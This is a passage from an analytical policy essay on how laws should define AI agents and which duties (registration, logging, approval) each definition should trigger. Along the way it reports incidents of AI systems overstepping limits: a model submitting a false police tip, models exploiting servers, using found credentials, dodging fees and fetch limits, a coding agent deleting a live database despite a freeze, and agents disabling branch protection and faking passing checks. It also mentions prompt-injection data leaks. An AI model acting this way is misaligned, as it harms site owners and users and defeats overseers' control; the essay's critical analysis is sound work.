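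Reading also uses the site's bandwidth. Suppose a research system fetches 300 pages of 2 megabytes each from a small online archive. Those 600 megabytes would hardly affect the archive, but if 10,000 users did the same on one day, it would have to send 6 terabytes.

Many sites now block automated readers, for reasons that may include cost. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes informal tests with Claude Code in September. CNN refused requests labeled as coming from Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request, and Booking.com's firewall required proof that the visitor wasn't a bot. A definition that treats reading as harmless doesn't account for the many site owners who object to automated reading.

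Finally, what a system learns can make a later harm possible. For example, a system that reads a family's calendar can learn when the house will be empty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), in one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude Mythos 5 came across working access credentials while reading files behind a local government's property map, and used them to send requests to the server. Reading the credentials didn't change any external state, but it enabled the model to do something that nobody had authorised.

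### A false tip to the police

The property map is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on October 9. Anthropic groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
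- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's page-fetching tool

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder that had a form for public tips. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, adding that it had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. Bot Mutiny notes that the website contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact boxes empty and submitted the form.

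The tip ended up in the spam folder, and homicide investigators never received it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. An effects-based definition handles this case easily, because the false murder tip stayed in the website's records whatever the model was trying to do. Knowing that the model's goal was to complete example tasks wouldn't have helped anyone predict the tip.

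This wasn't a reading task, so it doesn't show that a system told only to read will start filling in forms. Other cases come closer. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw and ran commands on the university's server. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee.

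Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI's agents have done similar things. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that they worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. An agent given a task that involves only finding information can therefore take actions that go well beyond reading.

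It is unclear how often this happens. Anthropic found most of its cases in a transcript review that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs with internet access. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company didn't publish the number of incidents or transcripts, or the share of runs affected.

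### Can a live browser be read-only?

A single browsing session can involve only reading, but it is less clear whether a company can honestly describe a system with a live browser as having read-only access.

A system shouldn't count as read-only if the only safeguard is an instruction to the model. The instructions in the Philadelphia case listed forbidden actions, and the model did something that wasn't on the list. A better instruction might have prevented the tip, but the browser would still have been able to send the form.

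Software outside the model's control can enforce a limit more reliably, for example by blocking every form. But the search box in a library catalogue is also a form, so the system would lose access to much of what it needs to read. Allowing only the HTTP methods that count as safe would let most searches through and stop most submissions. It would still fail on sites that misuse those methods, and it would not stop the system from sending private text in a URL.

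A tool that only fetches web pages may still change external state. Link-shortening services, for example, normally store a record that connects the short address to the long one, so a model that creates a short link by fetching a page leaves a lasting record on someone else's computer.

The alternatives differ in what they leave possible:

| Means of reading | Can it submit a form? | Can it carry private text to a stranger? |
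|---|---|---|
| Search of a stored copy of the web | No | No, though the search provider sees the query |
| Fetching pages from approved sites | Rarely | Only if an approved site passes it on |
| Fetching any address | Rarely | Yes |
| Live browser | Yes | Yes |

The stored copy is the only option in the table that is close to read-only in the ordinary sense, because the websites receive nothing. It is also the least useful for live fares or today's news. A list of approved sites is safer than open access but not completely secure. In the EchoLeak case, the data left through a service that Microsoft trusted.

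Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It did this even though it can retrain its models and write their instructions, and even though its new tools had already blocked every case in the report when the company tested them.

Under an effects-based definition, a live browser should therefore count as write access unless other software restricts it. The research system would be an agent if it used an ordinary browser but not if it searched a stored copy. A company could check which one its system used without judging the model's intentions.

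### Should a definition leave retrieval out?

AI systems read a great deal, and most of that reading is harmless. About half of the published tools that Stein studied only read data. If a rule required a person's approval for every agent action and counted searches as actions, users would have to approve even routine searches, such as looking up a recipe. Even a duty to keep logs would reduce users' privacy, because a complete log of a system's searches also records the illnesses, debts and political questions that its user looked up.

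People who want to exclude retrieval from the definition can also point to laws that already apply to it. Data-protection law requires organisations to keep personal data secure whichever program reads it. Computer-access laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibit unauthorised access even if the intruder alters nothing. Both would still apply to a read-only system that was not classed as an agent.

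These laws have gaps, though. Data-protection law covers information about people, so it doesn't protect a company's unreleased designs. The main offences in computer-access law require intent, and it may be hard to find a person who had it. The researcher with the statistics project may have wanted the data without knowing that the model would avoid the fee. The agency could perhaps still sue for the fee, but those offences don't fit the case well.

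The argument for counting retrieval systems as agents starts from security, where specialists usually divide what they protect into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing improper changes) and availability (keeping systems working). *Trust No AI* uses the same division to sort attacks on language-model systems. A test based on persistent changes mostly covers integrity, but a system that can't alter records can still reveal a secret or overload a website.

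NIST listed threats to all three among the risks that agents pose, but its scope sentence left out systems that only read. Hayum and colleagues give the example of an attacker who directs a hospital's database agent to extract patients' records. If that agent could only read the database and show its answers in a chat window, it would fall outside NIST's scope. Adding a tool that books appointments would bring it into scope, even though the records were just as exposed without the tool.

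They also note that people have to read a chatbot's answers to get any value from them, which provides some oversight. Nobody needs to read the 300 pages that a research system consulted, so a planted instruction on one of them can easily go unnoticed. This is a good reason to include long research tasks, but it applies less to a chatbot that runs one search and links to the page it used.

On balance, leaving retrieval out is reasonable for systems that read only public pages and can't submit anything. It is much harder to defend for the inbox assistant, because a leak from someone's email can do more damage than a mistaken calendar entry, which the owner can delete.

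### Counting a disclosure as a change

One way to repair the effects test is to state that disclosure to an outside party counts as a change of external state. This addition is fairly reasonable, because a leak puts information on a stranger's computer that wasn't there before. The stranger may keep it for years, whereas the booking agent's hold on a seat lapses after a day.

The added sentence would cover the EchoLeak flaw and the Deep Research leak, but it is far too broad. Every web search discloses the query to a search company, so the sentence, taken literally, would classify the search chatbot as an agent, along with any AI system that sends a request over the internet. That would be close to the network-egress test that made SB 1106 so hard to apply.

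A drafter could count only disclosures of non-public information, but this conflicts with the earlier rule that server logs don't count. Suppose the inbox assistant sends two requests to a weather site. One request's URL contains the name of a town, and the other's contains a paragraph from the user's medical file. The server logs both in the same way, and the user didn't intend either log entry. An inspector would have to read the URLs to count one and ignore the other.

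The repair is easier to apply to a system's capabilities than to each of its past actions. A system would then also qualify as an agent if it could both read non-public information and send something to an outside party.

| System | Can it read non-public information? | Can it send anything to outsiders? | Agent after the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals chatbot with published manuals | Only what the user types | No | No |
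| Search chatbot | Only what the user types | Yes | Doubtful |
| Research system limited to public pages | Only what the user types | Yes | Doubtful |
| Inbox assistant with web access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The doubtful cases arise because users type private information. Someone might paste a confidential contract into the search chatbot, which could then put a sentence from it into a query. A drafter could exclude whatever the user supplies in the conversation, but that would leave the contract unprotected. Without the exclusion, nearly every chatbot with web search would be an agent.

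Under this version, a company could take the inbox assistant out of the definition by removing its web access, which would also make a leak less likely. Some other ways of avoiding a definition, such as adding a confirmation button that people press without reading, do little for safety. The company would have to examine the whole product, however, because in the EchoLeak case data could leave through the software around the model rather than through a tool the model had called.

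"Outside party" also needs a definition. Before Claude Code fetches a page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of blocked sites. Saxton notes that it sends only the hostname, not the full address, but the hostname of a debt charity or a fertility clinic can still reveal something about the user. If Anthropic counts as an outside party, a system with the same check would disclose information every time it tried to read a page, even if the check blocked the page. It seems more sensible to treat companies that handle data to run the service as part of the system, and to let contracts and data-protection law govern how they use it.

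The salary example from Anthropic's comment to NIST is harder to handle. If an employee uses the agent and learns what colleagues earn, no outside party is involved. The drafter could write "anyone not entitled to the information" instead, but applying that wording would require a record of who may know what. Companies often have such a record for each file, but they are less likely to have one for conclusions an agent can draw by combining several files.

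The repair also covers only information that leaves a system. When Claude Mythos 5 queried the state database without paying, the agency lost a fee, but no secret reached an outsider. An effects test could cover the case by treating the unpaid fee as a change to the agency's finances. A rule against getting around access restrictions would cover it more directly, without requiring anyone to decide whether the system was an agent.

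## Is a system that only suggests code or drafts text an agent?

A definition based on effects excludes a code-suggestion tool because a programmer decides what happens to each suggested line. Companies have been speeding up these decisions, combining many into one, or having software make them.

### One line of code, four routes to the customer

Suppose an online shop wants to delete the accounts of customers who haven't logged in for two years. A model writes a line of code for this, but the line also picks out customers who order by phone and have never logged in at all. If it reaches the shop's live service, it will erase their records. It could get there by four routes:

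- The line appears beside the programmer's cursor, and she accepts it by pressing the Tab key. She later tests the file and releases it by hand.
- A coding agent includes the line in a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the team's shared code. A colleague approves the whole set at once.
- The agent saves its edits to the project without asking, and the programmer looks over the finished work before releasing it.
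- Software merges the agent's change into the shared code as soon as the tests pass, and installs the new version on the live service. Nobody has to do anything.

| Route | Effects-based definition | Goal-based definition (causal test) | Autonomy-based definition (user's role) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by keystroke | Not an agent | Doubtful | Operator |
| Approved in bulk | Agent | Agent | Approver |
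| Accepted automatically | Agent | Agent | Between approver and observer |
| Merged and released automatically | Agent | Agent | Observer |

Under an effects-based definition, a system that opens a pull request qualifies as an agent before it has touched anything a customer uses, because the request leaves a lasting record on the team's platform even if the colleague rejects the change. Someone writing a definition who cares only about the live service would have to name that service as the external state that matters, and only the last route would then clearly qualify.

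Approvals make no difference under a goal-based definition. The coding agent runs tests and rewrites whatever fails, so it would act differently if its code had different results. The completion tool mostly continues the text in front of it, and would probably offer the same line even if the shop's delete command did something else. An autonomy scale has no natural line between agents and other systems. Feng and colleagues include code suggestion in theirs, at the lowest level.

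Drafting text raises the same problem. An email assistant that shows a reply in a side panel changes nothing. If it saves the reply in the user's drafts folder, it makes a persistent change to her mail account, which is outside the system. NIST's January wording, read literally, covers this change, even though nobody else will see the draft unless she sends it. The test suggested earlier for an agent's memory file, whether anyone else relies on it, gives a better answer here too.

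### The same agent at two companies

New versions of the shared code usually reach the live service through a pipeline, a chain of programs that test, package and install them. Two companies could give the same coding agent a single permission, to write to the shared code. At one company an employee releases a new version every Friday, while at the other each change goes live within minutes. The agent can erase customers' records only at the second company, even though it has the same permission at both.

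An effects test has to examine what other programs do with a system's output, as well as the system's own permissions. The model's developer is badly placed to do this because it may not know which companies use its model, let alone how they release software. Even a code completion tool can start an automatic release. If the editor saves every change and another program installs every saved version, pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is the last thing a person does before customers are affected.

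*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a real pipeline of this kind at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. Manji, its technical lead, ran many coding agents at once, mostly through a personal account on GitHub, which hosted the company's code. Over twelve weeks the team merged 786 pull requests, and Manji links 657 of them to agents. Anything pushed to the production version went live automatically.

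The company required approval from an account other than the author's. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main code (excluding routine bot updates) had that approval. In 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to agents. GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by Manji, with nothing to distinguish the two.

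The rule also had gaps. Before October 3, agents had switched the protection off for individual merges, and a script had recorded failed checks as passing. On October 14, an agent merged a whole stack of changes through unprotected branches in under a minute. The company's rule deliberately covered only the main and production versions, so it did not apply to those branches.

The 27% comes from one startup with three engineers, so it may not be typical. But an inspector who asked whether a second person had approved each change would have found a recorded approval for every one, and neither the inspector nor Manji could have checked those records.

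### Do people read what they accept?

Developers often accept suggested code without checking it thoroughly. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) includes a survey of developers who use "next edit suggestions", where the editor proposes a change and the developer accepts it with one key. Only 28.6% said they always review the suggested code thoroughly, and 32.0% said they skim it or rarely check. More than half accept suggestions because the code looks clean. 57.2% prioritize checking whether the code does its job, and 12.3% explicitly check its security. These figures are self-reported, so actual checking may well be worse.

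Programmers' confidence in AI-assisted code is a poor guide to its security. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, summarises an experiment with programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. People who had an AI assistant often wrote less secure code than those without one, and were also more overconfident. The assistants in that experiment are out of date, but people may still be overconfident when using newer ones.

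Pull requests look more promising because they exist to be reviewed, but studies conflict on how often they are. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79% of agents' pull requests in one large dataset were merged without any outside comment or review. In another dataset the figure was 49%. After adjusting for factors such as change size and project popularity, the odds that a person reviewed a pull request were 63.7% lower if an agent had written it.

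In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of agents' merged pull requests in public projects had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written code. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

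Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. The choice of comparison also changes the result in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covers code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose involvement wasn't disclosed, against 78.9% from people. Within the same project, however, these agents' pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's. They were also typically longer, at 302 lines against 71, so reviewers had more to read.

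Much of the reviewing is also automated. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects. Among the agents' pull requests that received any review, AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% and people alone reviewed 8.1%. A person took part in about 42% of cases, not far below the 47% for human-written code, so automation may be changing code review as a whole, not just the review of agents' work.

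All these studies count what the platform records, which can be misleading, as Manji's case shows. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) classified the approver as an agent in only 54 merged pull requests, or 0.24%. In 33 of those, a person had finished reviewing and a bot only performed the merge. But the figure may understate how often agents approve code, because the same method would have counted every approval by Manji's agents as Manji's.

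There is some evidence that people exercise judgement rather than accept everything an AI proposes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. Human reviewers also went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Both engineers at Manji's company said review was worth doing when it tested a change against something outside the code.

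So some teams check the system's suggestions, while others approve them without checking. An approval button doesn't show which kind a team is, and neither does a high acceptance rate, because careful reviewers also accept most suggestions when the suggestions are good. A better test is to plant errors and see who notices, as Anthropic did with its testers.

### A freeze that was only an instruction

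The deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in July 2025 had a different cause. According to a Fortune article quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the tool and had declared a "code and action freeze" to protect the live system. He had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted the database anyway. When questioned, it output an explanation that it had panicked at empty query results. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can generate a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not it is true.

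In the online shop, a person had the faulty line on her screen and could have rejected it. Lemkin had no chance to reject the agent's change, because the agent had permission to alter the live database and the freeze was only a request that it could fail to follow. Yet Lemkin's arrangement nominally gave humans more control than the shop's did, because it required approval for everything.

Any definition that exempts systems which "only suggest" has to require other software to stop the system from acting before a person accepts its suggestion. As with read-only access, an instruction to the model isn't enough. If Lemkin's freeze had withdrawn the agent's write permission, a faulty deletion command would have produced an error message.

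### When a recommendation counts as a decision

This problem arose long before coding agents, in rules on automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. The obvious way to avoid the article is to have a person make the final decision by approving the computer's recommendation.

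The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

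The score was clearly automated, and refusing credit is clearly the sort of decision Article 22 covers. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it was less clear whether a score is itself a "decision". The court held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low, so the score played the determining role, regardless of who formally issued the refusal.

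The judges also considered what would happen if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, because it had decided nothing. The bank would have made the decision, but it couldn't explain the score because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would then have no way to get the explanation she had a right to. Someone whose account was deleted by a suggested line of code could end up in a similar position, because the programmer accepted the line and the toolmaker only suggested it.

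Under the ruling, SCHUFA's legal position depended on how the banks used its scores. If they had overruled low scores half the time, the same score might not have been a decision. An effects test similarly makes a coding agent's status depend on its customer's pipeline.

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, a system used in a high-risk field can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does something minor, such as a preparatory task, and doesn't profile people. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which were published for comment in May and aren't binding. Under the draft, a system that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is doing a preparatory task, but one that produces a specific recommendation on the case plays a "decisive role" and isn't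 exempt. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" can disqualify a system from the related exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

The test depends on the kind of output, so a company can apply it before anyone has used the product. But it treats a recommendation that officials usually ignore the same as one they always follow. According to the European Commission, human involvement, such as an approval button, doesn't change a system's purpose, and a provider can't make the system low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". If several components or agents together shape a decision, the Commission would judge them as one system.

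The provider's instructions, contracts and advertising determine a system's intended purpose, even when the provider doesn't know what customers will do with it. The European Commission would treat a tool marketed as suitable for everything as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the excluded use.

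California's limits on automated employment decisions depend on how much the employer relies on the system. From July 1, 2027, *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision and the employee must receive written notice. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state has such a ban on sole reliance.

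The law doesn't define "primarily". If a manager reads a system's recommendation, glances at a personnel file and signs, it isn't clear how much the manager relied on the system, or how to measure that. SB 947 partly addresses this through the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer has to prove that it either didn't primarily rely on the system or followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to keep records of how they decided. But the clause refers to systems used for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", apparently a leftover from an earlier draft, so an employer could argue that the burden doesn't shift when it dismisses someone.

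Corroboration may also be a weak check. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the June version of the bill required an independent investigation. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. If a warehouse scanner wrongly recorded a worker as idle for three hours and the system recommended dismissal, a manager could "corroborate" the recommendation by looking at the scanner's log. Business groups had opposed the bill, arguing that it would burden even low-risk tools. Supporters cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide with no human input.

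### Advice and persuasion

A drafted dismissal letter at least leads to a recorded decision, but advice often leaves no trace outside the user's head until she acts on it. NIST seems to treat an answer to the user as output, so on that reading a chatbot that persuades someone to sell her pension fund has not changed external state. The same model would be an agent if it sold the fund through her account, even though her loss would be the same.

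The traditional reply is that the user's free choice breaks the causal chain between the suggestion and its effects, because she saw the suggestion, could have rejected it, and decided for herself. Much of ordinary life depends on treating people this way. Newspapers, maps and cookbooks all affect the world through readers' choices, and the reasoning behind a definition of "agent" that covered every influence would apply to them too, even if its wording excluded them. Another worry is practical: users would have less reason to check suggestions if toolmakers were responsible for everything users accepted.

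The opposing view is that a person's reliance on a suggestion does little to break the causal link between the system and the effect when everyone expects that reliance. Vendors sell coding tools on the promise that programmers will write less themselves, and that benefit disappears if they recheck every line. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses industrial data to predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion before it is shown. One of the predictors is past acceptance, by the developer and within the project. The purpose is harmless, to avoid interrupting people with suggestions they'd reject, but it is hard to build such a tool and also maintain that acceptance is unforeseeable.

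Whether the person had a realistic chance to decide otherwise seems to matter more than whether their decision was predictable, because free choices can be predictable. Almost everyone would refuse to trade a new car for something worthless, for example, and they would still be choosing freely. The programmer who was shown one line had a realistic chance to reject it, if she had a minute to read it. A reviewer with 302 lines to read and forty more pull requests waiting had much less of a chance. The bank clerk in the SCHUFA case had little to examine, because the clerk couldn't see how the score had been calculated.

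California's legislature went further for health care in AB 2575, a 2026 bill on AI that supports clinical decisions. As Tobey and colleagues describe the version that passed, it protects health workers' freedom to override the system and stops developers and deployers from using a worker's choice as a defence when someone sues over the system's output.

Persuading large numbers of people is the hardest case for the free-choice view. Suppose ten million people ask a chatbot which of two savings accounts to open, and its wording moves 2% of them from one bank to the other. That is 200,000 accounts, a large and measurable effect. Yet each customer chose, and nobody could say which of them would have chosen differently had the wording changed. The AI Act already regulates one use of this kind by its purpose. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election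 or referendum, which depends on voters' choices.

### What a material reliance test would require

A drafter who accepted the second view could count a system's output as an effect when people materially rely on it. Colorado's SB 189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closest to this approach. It covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions in fields such as employment, lending and health care. WSGR Data Advisor's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. The law firm behind the article worries that this definition is so broad that the qualifier could be meaningless. The state's attorney general may clarify it.

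Counting how often people follow a system's output is not enough to show that the output affected outcomes. Suppose loan officers follow a score in 95 of 100 cases. If officers who never see the score reach the same result in 90 of 100 similar cases, the score has changed about five decisions. If they reach it in only 60, the score has changed about 35. The agreement rate is 95% either way, so a regulator needs a baseline from a comparison group of officers who work without the system, which a bank could test.

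The regulator would also need to know whether the reviewer was able to disagree with the system. Colorado law defines "meaningful human review" for appeals, but the definition is useful here too. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the available evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output". Manji's experience points to a more basic requirement, which is to record who made the decision separately from whose account was used.

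Responsibility for this reliance can depend on how the developer meant the tool to be used. WSGR Data Advisor reports that in discrimination cases Colorado divides liability by fault. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system as the developer intended or advertised and the system materially influenced the decision. Customers are liable for uses the developer didn't authorise. If the same approach applied to the online shop, the toolmaker might share responsibility if it had advertised code that needs no checking, but not if the shop had connected a completion tool to an automatic release without telling the toolmaker.

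The test would work badly as part of a general definition of "agent". A company can't measure reliance before it has customers, and the same product could count as an agent at a careless firm but not at a careful one. The test would also cover systems that few people consider agents, such as a navigation app whose directions drivers nearly always follow. Colorado avoids most of these problems by listing the decisions that matter, which don't include driving directions.

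## Which definition should trigger which duty?

Every definition so far has run into some practical complaint, and together the complaints amount to a list of what a workable trigger needs:

- Someone can check it before any harm occurs.
- The people who must check it have access to the facts.
- Checking costs little compared with the harm at stake.
- A company can't escape it by changing labels or paperwork while the product stays as dangerous as before.
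- The answer stays the same when a user changes a setting.
- It tracks the harm that the duty exists to prevent.

No single trigger works for every duty. Actual harm is the most accurate trigger, but nobody can check for it in advance. Traffic law has the same conflict. A police officer can measure a car's speed before any crash, but plenty of fast drivers never hit anyone. A law against injuring people with a car fits the harm exactly but applies only after an injury. Most countries have both, because speed limits are meant to prevent injuries and compensation claims help people who are injured anyway. Rules for agents can also use different triggers for different duties.

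### Six systems under four definitions

The effects column in this table depends on the system's permissions. The goal column applies Kenton and colleagues' causal test to the finished product. The authorisation column takes its question from the AI AGENT Act.

| System | Effects: can it make a lasting outside change? | Goals: would it act differently if its actions had other results? | Autonomy: does it take several actions without approval for each? | Authorisation: has a user formally appointed it to deal with an online service? |
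|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nightly script | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Retrieval chatbot | No | No | No | No |
| Code-suggestion tool | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on its settings | Usually not |
| Booking agent | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as an action | Only with the paperwork |

Half of the definitions count the thermostat and the script as agents. Requiring an agent to contain at least one AI model would exclude both, and the requirement would be easy to apply because a company knows whether its product contains one. It would suit a register of AI systems, but not a rule on deleting customer records.

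Only the goal test raises doubt about the code-suggestion tool. An inspector would have to run experiments to resolve that doubt, which is a lot of work for a product that can't delete anything in its basic form.

A keystroke can change whether the coding agent meets the autonomy definition, but whether it meets the effects definition changes only when someone grants or withdraws a permission. Permission changes happen less often and usually leave a record.

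The booking software searches for and rejects flights without asking the traveller, but asks before it pays. It is an agent if searches count as actions, but may not be if only payments count. Under the authorisation test, it is an agent for a traveller who completed the form but not for one who typed her password into the chat. That difference is acceptable for a duty of loyalty, which arises from an appointment, but not for a safety duty.

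### A definition tried on real products

Researchers have already had to apply a definition to products on sale. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. They declined to choose among the existing definitions and instead required parts of several at once:

- **Autonomy:** the product reaches at least level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where user and agent plan and work together.
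- **Goals:** it accepts a high-level task and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- **Effects:** it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

A product also had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skill. It needed some sign of importance too, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Language models found 95 candidates, and 30 passed every test. The drop from 95 to 30 is the combined effect of all the filters, so it doesn't measure how strict the definition of an agent was on its own.

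Legislators can learn most from how Staufer and colleagues turned vague properties into things they could look up. They judged "goal complexity", for example, by whether a demonstration showed three tool calls, which anyone can count without running an experiment. The count is crude, since a chatbot that runs three searches would also reach it. Requiring write access does more to exclude such systems. Staufer and colleagues also distinguished browser agents from the web search in ChatGPT and Claude, which mainly retrieves and summarises.

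The survey left out GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool but included Claude Code because it can perform general tasks through code. This distinction has little to do with danger. A coding-only agent can delete a database and a booking agent can spend people's money, yet both would fail the generality test. Generality is a sensible filter for a survey of influential products, but a legislator who copied it would exempt many of the systems that most need rules.

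Settings made ranking difficult here too, because a single product ranked at level 1 in regular chat and at levels 3 to 5 in "deep research". For platforms on which customers build their own agents, the researchers assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up.

The researchers relied on public information and ran no tests of their own. They found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A regulator would need the power to demand this information, and a duty to register is one way to provide that power.

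### Registration and logging

A register records which systems exist, what they can access and who is responsible for them. A definition based on granted access suits the duty to register because the organisation that runs an agent can read its list of permissions before launch, and adding an approval button doesn't change that list. The organisation doesn't have to run experiments on the agent's goals or guess how closely employees will supervise it.

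Connecting a new tool changes an agent's access, and a company may do that every week. The simplest way to avoid a new filing each time is to register the most access the company will allow the agent, not the access it has today. An engineer who connected a release system on Tuesday and removed it on Thursday would then have nothing to file, if the entry already covered releases.

The duty should fall mainly on the organisation that deploys the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as joint products, in which the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Only the customer knows, for example, that it has connected the agent to its payroll.

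If write access alone triggered the duty to register an agent, the register would fill with trivial entries. A company whose 2,000 employees each had an assistant that could edit their own calendar would file 2,000 entries, and the entry for its payroll agent would be hard to find among them. A narrower trigger would cover only permission to change other people's records, money or equipment.

Model capability would be a worse trigger for a register. *Mind the Gap* attributes no agency to a huge, state-of-the-art model that only writes text, but a lot to a smaller, older one that works in a loop and can write to a database. A register based on capability would list the first model and could miss the second.

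Logging can use the same trigger because a log has to exist before something goes wrong, and waiting for an actual effect would start it too late. But the trigger only determines which systems keep logs, not what they record. Hacker and Holweg (2026) warn in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that recording every step of an autonomous agent could consume an enormous amount of storage and energy.

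The booking agent makes 40 calls per trip, 34 of which are reads. If each read returned 2 megabytes, a log that kept everything would grow by 680 gigabytes a day at 10,000 daily trips. Keeping only the address and time of each read, and the full content of the few writes, would cut this to a tiny fraction. Investigators would lose some evidence, because a page that misled the agent may have changed by the time they look for it. A reasonable compromise is to keep full copies for a few days and the short record for longer.

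The disclosure repair is useful for deciding which systems need a log, because a system that reads private material and can send data out needs one even if it can't edit anything.

### Approval of single actions

Anthropic's experiment with testers showed that people stop paying attention when they have to approve everything. An approval duty should therefore cover very few actions, and the best candidates are irreversible actions that affect something outside the system. If irreversible calls occur at the rate Anthropic estimated, a user whose agent made 1,000 calls would face eight approval requests instead of 1,000.

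Some developers had moved in this direction by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, including file edits, while four browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. Perplexity's Comet browser had no such stops. The browser agents that stopped for payments came closest to the rule proposed here, because payments are usually harder to undo than file edits.

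Autonomy can't trigger a duty to get approval, because autonomy is itself a measure of how much approval an agent needs. A law that required approval for the actions of "highly autonomous" agents would stop applying to an agent as soon as its developer complied.

A rule about single actions misses losses that build up gradually. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked. Later, at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An approval rule might have prevented the PlayStation giveaway, but no single cube sale would justify interrupting someone to ask for approval. A cap on losses across the whole task, say $50 a day, would work better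 for these small losses.

### Incident reports and liability

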